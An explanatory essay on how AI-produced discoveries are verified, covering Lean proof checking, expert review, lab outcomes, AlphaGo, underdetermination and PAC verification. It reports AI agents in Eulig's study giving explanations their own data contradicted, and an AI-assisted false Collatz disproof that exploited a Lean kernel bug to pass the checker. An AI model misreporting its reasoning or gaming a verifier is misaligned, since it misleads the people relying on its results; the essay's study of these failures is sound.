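# Verifying superhuman discoveries: experiment, expert judgement and machine-checked proof

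## What does it mean to verify a discovery that no expert could have made?

Verification means finding out whether a proposed result is correct. In science and mathematics, this has mostly been done by people who could have produced the result themselves, given enough time and luck. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results that perhaps no person could have produced, and two announcements from the autumn of 2026 show how much the methods of checking them can differ.

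On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Lean and Mathlib communities used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to certify its 17 million lines of code within a day, although nobody had read the proof through (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two months earlier Anthropic had announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had found a previously unknown enzyme system. The search took 21.5 hours, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), and nobody knew what the system did when it was announced.

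The two cases differ in how they can be checked. A computer could establish that the proof was valid, whereas only laboratory work can show what an enzyme does. It therefore helps to distinguish generation, which is producing a candidate result such as a proof, hypothesis, molecule or program, from verification, which is finding out whether the candidate is right. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI has made generation fast but verification little faster, so hypotheses pile up waiting for specialists to check them by hand. Cory-Wright, a co-author of that paper, restates its argument in economic terms in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, saying that the scarce resource is now knowing which ideas to trust, rather than the ideas themselves. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues encountered the problem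 in practice in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Databases of biological sequences double in size every four years, and even systematic surveys of them end with an expert looking through the finds.

The imbalance also affects the record of what AI has achieved. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most AI-enabled discoveries of recent months came in areas where verification is relatively fast. In mathematics, agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's open problems each month. The number of confirmed discoveries depends on the capacity to confirm them as well as the capacity to make them, so it cannot show by itself whether models are better at mathematics than at biology.

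### Three ways to check a result

Checking a derivation by rule means comparing each step of an argument with a fixed list of permitted steps. A clerk or a computer can do this without judging the conclusion or knowing where the argument is heading. But an argument can pass every step and still start from false premises, or prove a statement slightly different from the one people cared about. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to start from, so the method does not fully carry over to them. The checker can also be faulty. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's core checking program and others like it, after AI models became good at finding them.

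Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle are programs that check every step of a proof written as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes two attractions: researchers can trust AI-generated work that passes, and they can build on the definitions and minor theorems that others have added to Lean's library. Writing the code used to be the obstacle. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that people no longer needed to write Lean because AI would generate it, and that Anthropic's full formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before had attracted little attention.

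Expert evaluation compares a result with what qualified people already know and expect, as in peer review or a second opinion from a doctor. It is faster than most experiments, applies to anything a person can read, and catches faults that no rule covers, such as a badly chosen question. But experts disagree. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) notes that one scientist may approve of an analysis decision that another seriously objects to, and that in noisy biological data such small decisions can reverse the conclusion. Experts who agree may have learned the same habits from the same textbooks, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

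An outcome check compares a prediction with what happens when somebody builds, runs or measures the thing. For example, a lab can make a designed protein and test whether it sticks to its target. People still have to judge what to measure, and a drug can improve a blood test while leaving patients no better off. Measurements can also be wrong. Cornelio and colleagues recall the astronomer Walter Adams, whose 1924 claim to have confirmed Einstein's prediction that gravity reddens light rested on flawed measurements and assumptions. They also cite early claims of arsenic-based life, which nobody could replicate.

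Even competent measurements can conflict, as they did in the search for a genetic variant that predicts who will respond to the diabetes drug metformin. In Anthropic's account, a 2011 paper reported such a variant and replicated the finding in two groups of patients. A year later, another research programme tested the same variant in people with pre-diabetes and found nothing. An analysis that pooled five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than the first paper had reported. Checking an outcome in biology or medicine therefore usually takes more than one measurement, and the repetition adds to the work.

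### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a stated task if it achieves better outcomes than the best human experts. We use outcomes rather than ratings because a judge may mistake an answer for an error if they would not have found it themselves.

Suppose an expert answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A system gets the same 80 right, plus 10 that the expert misses, and gives the same wrong answers as the expert on the last 10. The system has 90 correct answers and the expert has 80. If the expert then grades the system using their own answers as the key, the system still scores 90, but it loses marks on the 10 questions that only it got right. A second system that copies the expert's answers scores 100, though only 80 of them are correct.

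Real judges mark less mechanically, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. A weak chess player, for example, can follow a grandmaster's combination once it is on the board. Ratings are informative to the extent that judges can recognise good answers. They fail when nobody can explain the reasons for an answer in terms the judge can follow, or when the reasons become clear only later, and a rating alone does not show whether either is the case. A judge out of their depth may reject a correct answer, but may equally accept a wrong one because it reads well.

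One way round the difficulty is to set questions whose answers have been established independently. BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of AI models on biological data, has 99 such questions. For example, a model might have to identify the virus infecting a patient from only a record of the RNA in a sample, when a separate laboratory test has already identified it. Someone who could not have solved the question can then mark the answer. Anthropic asked up to five specialists to try each question, and no specialist who tried could solve 23 of them. Claude Mythos Preview, the best of the models tested, scored 30 per cent on those 23.

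That is evidence of ability beyond these particular panels. But five specialists are not the best in the world, and the models could not reliably repeat many of their successes. Each model tried every question five times. Of the hard questions that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved at least once, it solved 44 per cent only once or twice. For the questions that people could also solve, the figure was 9 per cent.

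Lab tests can compare proteins designed by AI with those designed by people. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Mythos Preview designed proteins to attach to RBX1, a regulatory protein, with a hit rate (the share of tested candidates that work) of 40 per cent. Human entrants in an earlier contest had a hit rate of 3.7 per cent. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on expert opinion of the designs. But the human figure covers the contest's entrants as a group, while superhuman performance is defined by comparison with the best humans.

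### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known case of experts doubting a move that a computer got right comes from Go. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone well out from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's.

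Commentators doubted the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that it went against all conventional teaching. He added that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. Lee took unusually long to reply. He resigned after 211 moves and said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading during the game.

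Part of the trouble was that AlphaGo's search selected moves for the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. Such moves can look slack to someone counting points, and professionals repeatedly said that AlphaGo's play looked mistaken at first and deliberate in hindsight.

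Such doubts are easier to settle in Go because the rules decide the winner, so no panel has to agree that the play was good. But the rules score whole games, not single moves. Lee's resignation vindicated move 37 in the sense that AlphaGo went on to win, but it did not show that no other move was better.

An observer also can't learn much from how surprising a move is. A DeepMind researcher told the University of Toronto that Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had surprised AlphaGo too, and that the program's estimate was again one in ten thousand. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo played a move that looked like an error, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was a mistake or a creative new idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the program had made a bad mistake early in that game, but it still won.

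### Judging a result and judging a system

People arguing about AI discoveries often conflate three questions: whether the result is correct, whether it is new and important, and whether the system that made it is better than experts in general. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Rule-checking, expert evaluation and outcome checks test whether a discovery is correct, not whether it is important. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) observes that producing a correct finding isn't very hard, for instance by chaining together a few known facts, and that the hard part is finding one that matters. Researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion, so the commentary expected some experts to call an AI's work groundbreaking while others called it obvious. It also doubted that an indisputable AI discovery would come soon, which results in mathematics have since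 proved wrong. Its distinction between correctness and importance has held up better. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to give people insight and understanding and that the AI proofs have not, a criticism one can accept while still holding that the theorem is true.

Whether a system beats the experts in general depends on its whole record, and a single brilliant result is weak evidence about that. AlphaGo won the Seoul match 4–1, but judging by the most celebrated moves alone, AlphaGo's 37th and Lee's 78th, the two players would seem equal. The score also leaves some room for luck, since a player facing an equal opponent would do at least that well about 19 per cent of the time. In May 2017 a later version of the program beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in all three of their games. A player no better than its opponents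 would win seven or more of the eight games across both matches only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

Go players finish their games in public, so everyone can count the losses. In research, the number of attempts behind a success is often harder to see. Without that number, one cannot distinguish a system that is usually right from one that makes many guesses.

A system's good record does not make a particular result correct. Just after Lee's move 78, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent, but it lost the game. A system whose protein designs work 40 per cent of the time may be far ahead of the people it competes with, but its next untested design is still more likely to fail than to work.

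## Can reasoning alone settle a claim about the physical world?

A laboratory test would show whether a new protein design works, but tests take time and money. Even a system that reasoned far better than any person could not skip testing for most claims about the physical world. Reasoning can only work with existing observations, which often fit more than one explanation. The exceptions are claims that existing observations already settle, and there may be many of these that nobody has noticed.

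Several hypotheses can fit the same data. A new observation may distinguish between them, but only if we make assumptions about instruments and surroundings, any of which could be wrong. When a claim covers conditions that nobody has observed, there are no data from those conditions to check it against, and careful reasoning about existing data cannot supply them.

### Rival theories and hidden assumptions

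Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the evidence does not single out one theory. Astronomers faced this problem in the sixteenth century. Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Tycho Brahe later proposed that the Sun circles the Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. The two systems predict the same apparent movements of the planets, so watching those movements could not show which was right. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, but both systems implied these phases, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is a way of training AI models on problems with checkable answers).

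Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the difficulty exact. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some data D:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first factor on the right measures how much better H₁ predicts the data than H₂ does. If they predict the data equally well, the factor is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A better reasoner might calculate the factor more accurately but cannot change its value.

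People often set the prior odds by favouring simpler theories, which is a useful guide but can mislead. Patel notes that Copernicus's original system was less accurate and no simpler than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred one. Copernicus disliked one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices and had to add extra circles to do without it.

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. To predict an observation, a scientist must also assume that the instruments work, that nothing unknown is interfering, and so on. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

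Nineteenth-century astronomers twice made the same sensible inference, that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of a known one, and only observation could show that they were right the first time and wrong the second. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the laws were correct and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, turning by an extra 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's laws, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915.

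### The search for stellar parallax

One observation could decide between the systems of Copernicus and Brahe. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills when you walk past it. Astronomers call this shift parallax. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a moving Earth in the 3rd century BC, and for two thousand years afterwards nobody could detect parallax.

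Either the Earth stood still or the stars were too far away for the shift in their positions, called parallax, to show. According to Archimedes, Aristarchus supposed that the stars were immensely far away. He was right, but he could not demonstrate it. *The History of Astrometry* (Perryman, 2012) explains that the human eye cannot measure angles much smaller than an arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, whereas the parallax of even the nearest stars is around one arcsecond, sixty times smaller. Even a perfect reasoner with every naked-eye record would have had practically no evidence to decide between the two explanations.

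Astronomers had accepted the Earth's motion long before Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel finally published a convincing parallax measurement, for the star 61 Cygni, in 1838. They relied on other evidence, which also came from observation. Newton's laws explained the planets' observed orbits, and in the 1720s James Bradley, while looking for parallax, had found a different yearly shift in the stars' positions that the Earth's motion explains.

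Bessel's measurement also rested on assumptions. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (Reid and Menten, 2020) examines them by reanalysing his data. Bessel had measured 61 Cygni's position against two fainter stars. One gave a parallax of 0.369 arcseconds and the other 0.260, a larger gap than chance would readily explain. He combined them to get 0.314, give or take 0.020. He suggested that the second reference star might be close enough to have a noticeable parallax itself. This was reasonable, but the Gaia satellite has since shown that both reference stars are very distant. Gaia measured 61 Cygni's parallax as 0.286 arcseconds.

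Reid and Menten suspect the weather was the cause, because temperature affected the telescope's measuring screw. But Bessel's data alone could not show how large the correction should be. When Reid and Menten chose the correction that best fitted the data from the second star, the fit improved greatly, but the parallax fell from 0.260 to 0.213, further from the modern figure. The data from the first star favoured a correction in the opposite direction, though very imprecisely. Only a modern measurement showed what size of correction would make the results from the two stars agree.

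### Checking a learner you do not trust

Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this question by asking how much someone with few observations can learn from an untrusted source with many. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020), a "prover" studies a large amount of data and proposes a rule for predicting something, such as whether a patient has a disease. A verifier with less data must decide whether to accept the rule, although the prover may be lying and may have unlimited computing power.

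Let D be the unknown distribution that generates the data, which consist of cases x with yes-or-no labels y. The loss of a rule h, written L_D(h), is the probability that h gives the wrong label for a new case from D. Let H be a class of candidate rules, and let L_D(H) be the lowest loss achievable within it. A rule is "ε-good" if

L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε

where ε is a small margin of error. The class H is PAC verifiable (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if there is an efficient verifier V and an efficient honest prover P that meet two conditions for every distribution D and every positive ε and δ:

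- **Completeness:** after interacting with P, V outputs an ε-good rule with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** after interacting with any prover at all, V either rejects or outputs an ε-good rule, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A looser version allows a loss of up to α × L_D(H) + ε, for some α greater than 1.

The number of observations needed to learn a good rule depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible combination.

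If the verifier knows that some rule in the class is perfect, it can easily check a proposed rule by trying it on fresh cases and counting the mistakes. The number of cases this takes does not depend on d, while the number needed to learn a rule grows with d, so the saving has no upper limit.

Verification is harder when there may be no perfect rule. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller asking a million dollars for a model with 80 per cent accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80 per cent with a modest sample. But the model is a bad buy if another of the same kind could reach 99 per cent, so the buyer also needs evidence that no model of that kind is much better.

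A prover can sometimes supply reasoning that reduces how much a verifier has to check. Suppose a drug company claims that no cut-off dose predicts well which patients will recover. It reports that 20 per cent of all patients took less than 5 milligrams and recovered, while another 20 per cent took more than 5 milligrams and did not. A cut-off rule predicts that patients recover if they take more than t milligrams. If t is 5 or more, the rule is wrong about the first group, and if t is 5 or less, it is wrong about the second, so every such rule is wrong about at least 20 per cent of patients. The verifier needs only a small sample to check the two percentages, and does not have to try every cut-off.

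Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to rules made of many thresholds and construct a class for which a prover hardly helps. Their main sample bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors, are below.

| Class of rules | Observations to learn | Observations to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Any class known to contain a perfect rule | At least d/ε | 1/ε² |
| Rules with d thresholds, ε fixed | At least d | √d |
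| A specially constructed class, ε fixed | d | At least d |

The verifier in the second row has only the looser guarantee, with α equal to 2. Learning to that standard without a prover would still take about d observations, so the saving comes from the prover's help.

Mutreja and Shafer (2022) later proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that, for any class, a verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² observations if there is no promise that a good rule exists. With d at 10,000, a prover's help might therefore cut the requirement from about 10,000 observations to 100, ignoring constants, but not to ten.

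With a prover's help, the verifier can also use observations that are easier to collect. For one broad class of rules, Goldwasser and colleagues give a method in which the prover can choose which cases to examine, as an experimenter does, while the verifier sees only random ones. The verifier asks the prover about particular cases and hides among them some whose answers it already knows, so it can catch a prover who lies.

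The verifier needs some data. If different rules are correct in two possible worlds, a dishonest prover in the first could send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send in the second. A verifier with no observations of its own could not tell which world it was in, no matter how clever it was.

These theorems assume that the verifier can sample from the distribution the claim is about. Many scientific claims extend to higher energies, other species or patients unlike those in the trial, and a sample from the original conditions cannot confirm what will happen there.

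### Right answers with wrong explanations

People often trust a claim about new conditions because they have an explanation of why it should hold. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) found that some AI agents gave explanations that their own data contradicted.

The agents ran a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reached the detector. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of the first one, which is higher for muons. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, five times with each of four sets of instructions, which ranged from an open question to the full formula for this measure. Eight more runs used two Gemini 2.5 models.

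In four of the twenty Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with bad physics. Three of the five Claude agents given the open question made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons arriving in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was 92 per cent for electrons and 69 per cent for muons. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper initial burst of light, but the first nanosecond contained 37 per cent of the muons' photons and only 17 per cent of the electrons'.

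Their measure separated the particles for a different reason. Electron events produced about eight times as many photons, and a few of these arrived late and made the events longer, so most of the light fell in the early part. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only a few photons, the early share was 51 per cent for both.

An agent that checks one claim against the data may not check the next. Eulig planted a false statement in one set of instructions, and all five Claude agents rejected it after checking the data. One of them then defended its choice of measure by claiming that muon light was spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its data showed 6.7.

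This small study covers one simulated detector, with five Claude runs per set of instructions, and Eulig alone classified the results. It shows that this failure happens but not how often, and stronger models may do better. It is also mainly evidence of poor reasoning, not of a limit on reasoning, because the numbers that contradicted the agents were already in their data and a more careful agent could have found them.

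Eulig proposes a check that works even when the data are not already available. The checker works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then tests whether the prediction is correct. This would have flagged four of the seven bad explanations. A second check, which requires knowing a correct measure in advance, would have flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how well they would work on new cases. A wrong explanation can still pass if its predictions happen to be correct under every condition tested.

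### How much could a better reasoner get from existing data?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes an ambitious case for reasoning. People on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 receive a message in the flickering of stars. It begins with a grid of about four million bits, and another grid follows every ten years. They study each grid intensively, work out much of the physics of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the senders.

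Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his evidence. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but he argues that human scientists are far from this limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame.

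History gives this view some support. Astronomers had recorded the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's theory explained it. Reanalysis can also yield better answers from old measurements. Friedrich von Struve discarded half of his data on the star Vega and published a parallax of 0.261 arcseconds, twice the modern value of 0.130. Reid and Menten used all of his data, allowed for temperature and got 0.151, which is much closer, though their margin of error was a wide 0.058.

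If two theories make different predictions about data already collected, reasoning may be enough to choose between them. An AI that could read every paper and reanalyse every public dataset might find many such cases. It could notice that a result in one field explains an anomaly in another, or that an old dataset could be used to test a new theory.

But even in *That Alien Message*, reasoning does not settle everything. After years of work on the first grid, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes according to fixed rules. The choice between them has to wait for the second grid, whose first 128 bits are enough to settle it, and the winning theory needs a major revision after the third.

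A webcam video of a falling apple might suggest general relativity to a brilliant observer, but it could not show that the theory was better than Newton's. Over a fall of one metre, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in 10¹⁶, far too small for a webcam to record.

Coming up with the right hypothesis is still a large part of the work. A discussion of *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* covered a program that had found physical laws in data after its makers told it what kind of law to look for. One commenter called noticing the right hypothesis "half the battle", and Yudkowsky agreed that the program's success did not support his claim about superintelligence.

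Choosing better hypotheses also reduces the number of wasted tests. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. If one in ten is productive, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91 per cent of tests, against 19 per cent for one with β = 0.1, and so progresses nearly five times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches a limit of nine times. However, the model assumes that every hypothesis needs a test, so it cannot show that tests are necessary.

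DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, takes a middle position. He expects that machines may eventually extract far more from existing evidence than people do now, but he also writes, "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

### What could an outsider confirm?

Suppose an AI claims to have found an important pattern in published data. An outsider can rerun the analysis and confirm that the pattern is there. This rerun does not show that the pattern will appear in new data, because a system that tries enough hypotheses on one dataset will find some that fit by chance.

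The danger grows with the number of questions the system asks, particularly if each depends on the answers to earlier ones. The best methods for answering k such questions reliably need an amount of data that grows roughly with √k, according to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026). Asking ten thousand times as many questions therefore takes about a hundred times as much data. A system that works without rest could exhaust a dataset that would have lasted human researchers for years.

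Ngo and Kim also offer a way to reduce the amount of data the outsider needs. The learner publishes its result together with a certificate that lists the answers to all its questions. Anyone can then check those answers against their own sample, whose size needs to grow only with the logarithm of k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of k is about 14. The outsider can even draw the sample from a different population, and if the certificate passes, the result very probably holds for that population too. The reduction can be larger than Mutreja and Shafer's limit allows because the certificate shows only that the result is as good as a particular algorithm would have produced, not that it is close to the best possible.

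Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using PAC verification to check some scientific studies more cheaply than by repeating them. One example is a study claiming that no genetic variant on a certain chromosome is associated with a disease. The verifier would need evidence that no variant predicts the disease appreciably better than a prediction that ignores genes. This would still take fresh data from patients, though perhaps less than the original study used.

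An outsider can also test a theory on data that the reasoner has not seen. In *That Alien Message*, teachers show students the first 32 rows of a grid and ask them to predict the other 224. Published data are less suitable for testing an AI because it may have seen them in training. Unpublished or future measurements are safer, provided the AI commits to a prediction first. Le Verrier told astronomers where to look for Neptune, so they could test his prediction without trusting or even following his reasoning.

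## How does a proof assistant verify a proof that nobody has read?

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof has to trust the checking program and know what the theorem states, but they don't have to trust whoever found the proof or follow their reasoning. This is most useful when a proof is too long for people to check, although some striking results are short enough for people to check themselves.

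### Proofs that people can check

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and a second polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The first map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that whenever a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it.

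In July 2026 a 216-character counterexample appeared on social media. A mathematician could check it by differentiating the polynomials, multiplying out the determinant to see that it is constant, and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point and so has no inverse. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) cited it later that month as a sign that language models had become good at finding counterexamples.

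The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fill about 74 per cent of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof consisting of about 300 pages and a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005 anyway.

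Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent, so he led a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. His team finished in August 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the work took about 20 person-years and produced some 500,000 lines. AI has since made the writing much faster. Hales notes that Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary. Pruning cut one proof, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

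### How Lean checks a small theorem

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 equals 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The proof should come after `:=`, but this example has only `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts for any missing step. People use it to sketch a long proof and fill in the gaps later. A real proof of this theorem is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

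Lean checks proofs by type checking, a method that many programming languages use to catch mistakes. In these languages every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects an attempt to divide text by 7. Lean also treats each statement as a type, and the values of that type are the statement's proofs. To prove a statement, one writes an expression, called a proof term, whose type is that statement.

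A slightly larger theorem shows how this works:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

It states that for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true then so is "Q and P". The proof is a function that takes any proof h of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the function's type:

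1. The input h has the type P ∧ Q.
2. The second half of h, written h.2, therefore has the type Q, and h.1 has the type P.
3. The angle brackets pair the two halves in their new order, and the pair has the type Q ∧ P.
4. The whole function therefore has the type P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the proof had ended with ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would have arrived at P ∧ Q in the third step and rejected the proof.

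Long proofs work the same way, but hardly anyone writes their proof terms by hand. People and AI systems mostly write tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and another part of Lean turns the tactics into a proof term. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes that part as untrusted by design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Mistakes in it don't endanger the result, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

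Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. The first says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick a member of any collection that isn't empty. The third allows mathematicians to treat related objects as the same, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. A Lean command lists all the axioms that a theorem depends on, including those used by the theorems it relies on. A `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears in this list as an extra axiom.

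The rules and axioms could in principle contradict each other. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of extremely large infinity. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also agree on every statement in second-order arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts this set theory therefore has no reason to doubt such a theorem merely because its proof uses Lean's logic.

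### Why it doesn't matter who found the proof

The kernel does the same work on a given proof whether a student or a superhuman AI found it. Finding a proof can mean searching through a vast number of possible arguments, but the kernel checks only one, in which every step is supplied. A human referee has a harder job because they must fill in the steps that authors leave out as obvious. The further the author's ability exceeds the referee's, the less reliably the referee can do this.

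Checking time depends mainly on the length of the formal proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a program called con-leche checked the proof's 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes 15 seconds, or about 7,500 a second, using 64 threads (streams of calculation) in parallel. Another program, nanoda, took nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads. Both checked a file of about 62 gigabytes.

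Length is the main factor, but a single step can also require a long calculation. Calculations in five of the proof's 175,187 files exceeded the default step limit of a third checker, lean4lean. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

Proofs may still become too long for the checkers to handle, though the sophistication of their ideas is not an obstacle. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one collection of Lean code with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the present way of running separate checkers will not work at that size, and that the checkers need more compact files and a way to check a library in increments.

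### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All this assumes that the kernel works correctly, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. The case involved the Collatz conjecture, which is about a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

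On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, that exploited a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled certain definitions. The proof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and both the kernel and nanoda accepted it.

Lean defines many types by listing rules for building their members. A whole number, for example, is either zero or one more than another whole number. Some definitions are nested, meaning that the type refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one before using it. De Moura explains that if none of the rules mentioned one of the definition's parameters, that parameter disappeared during the conversion and the kernel never checked it. Someone could supply an invalid expression for that parameter and use it to prove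 a contradiction.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because Lean checks such definitions before passing them to the kernel. Kumar's file bypassed that check and sent the definition directly to the kernel.

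Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language, missed the problem because of an unrelated bug. It checked the parameter, but it failed to check a name in a different kind of expression, and the invalid expression in Kumar's file was of that kind. A fix had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the file had been checked with an older version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

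In Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, a long-standing developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He preferred kernels that assume very little. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers construct types like these outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction.

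Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. The AI found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This answers Paulson's complaint about independent checkers, but not his argument for smaller kernels. Lean's developers have since begun work on simpler kernels.

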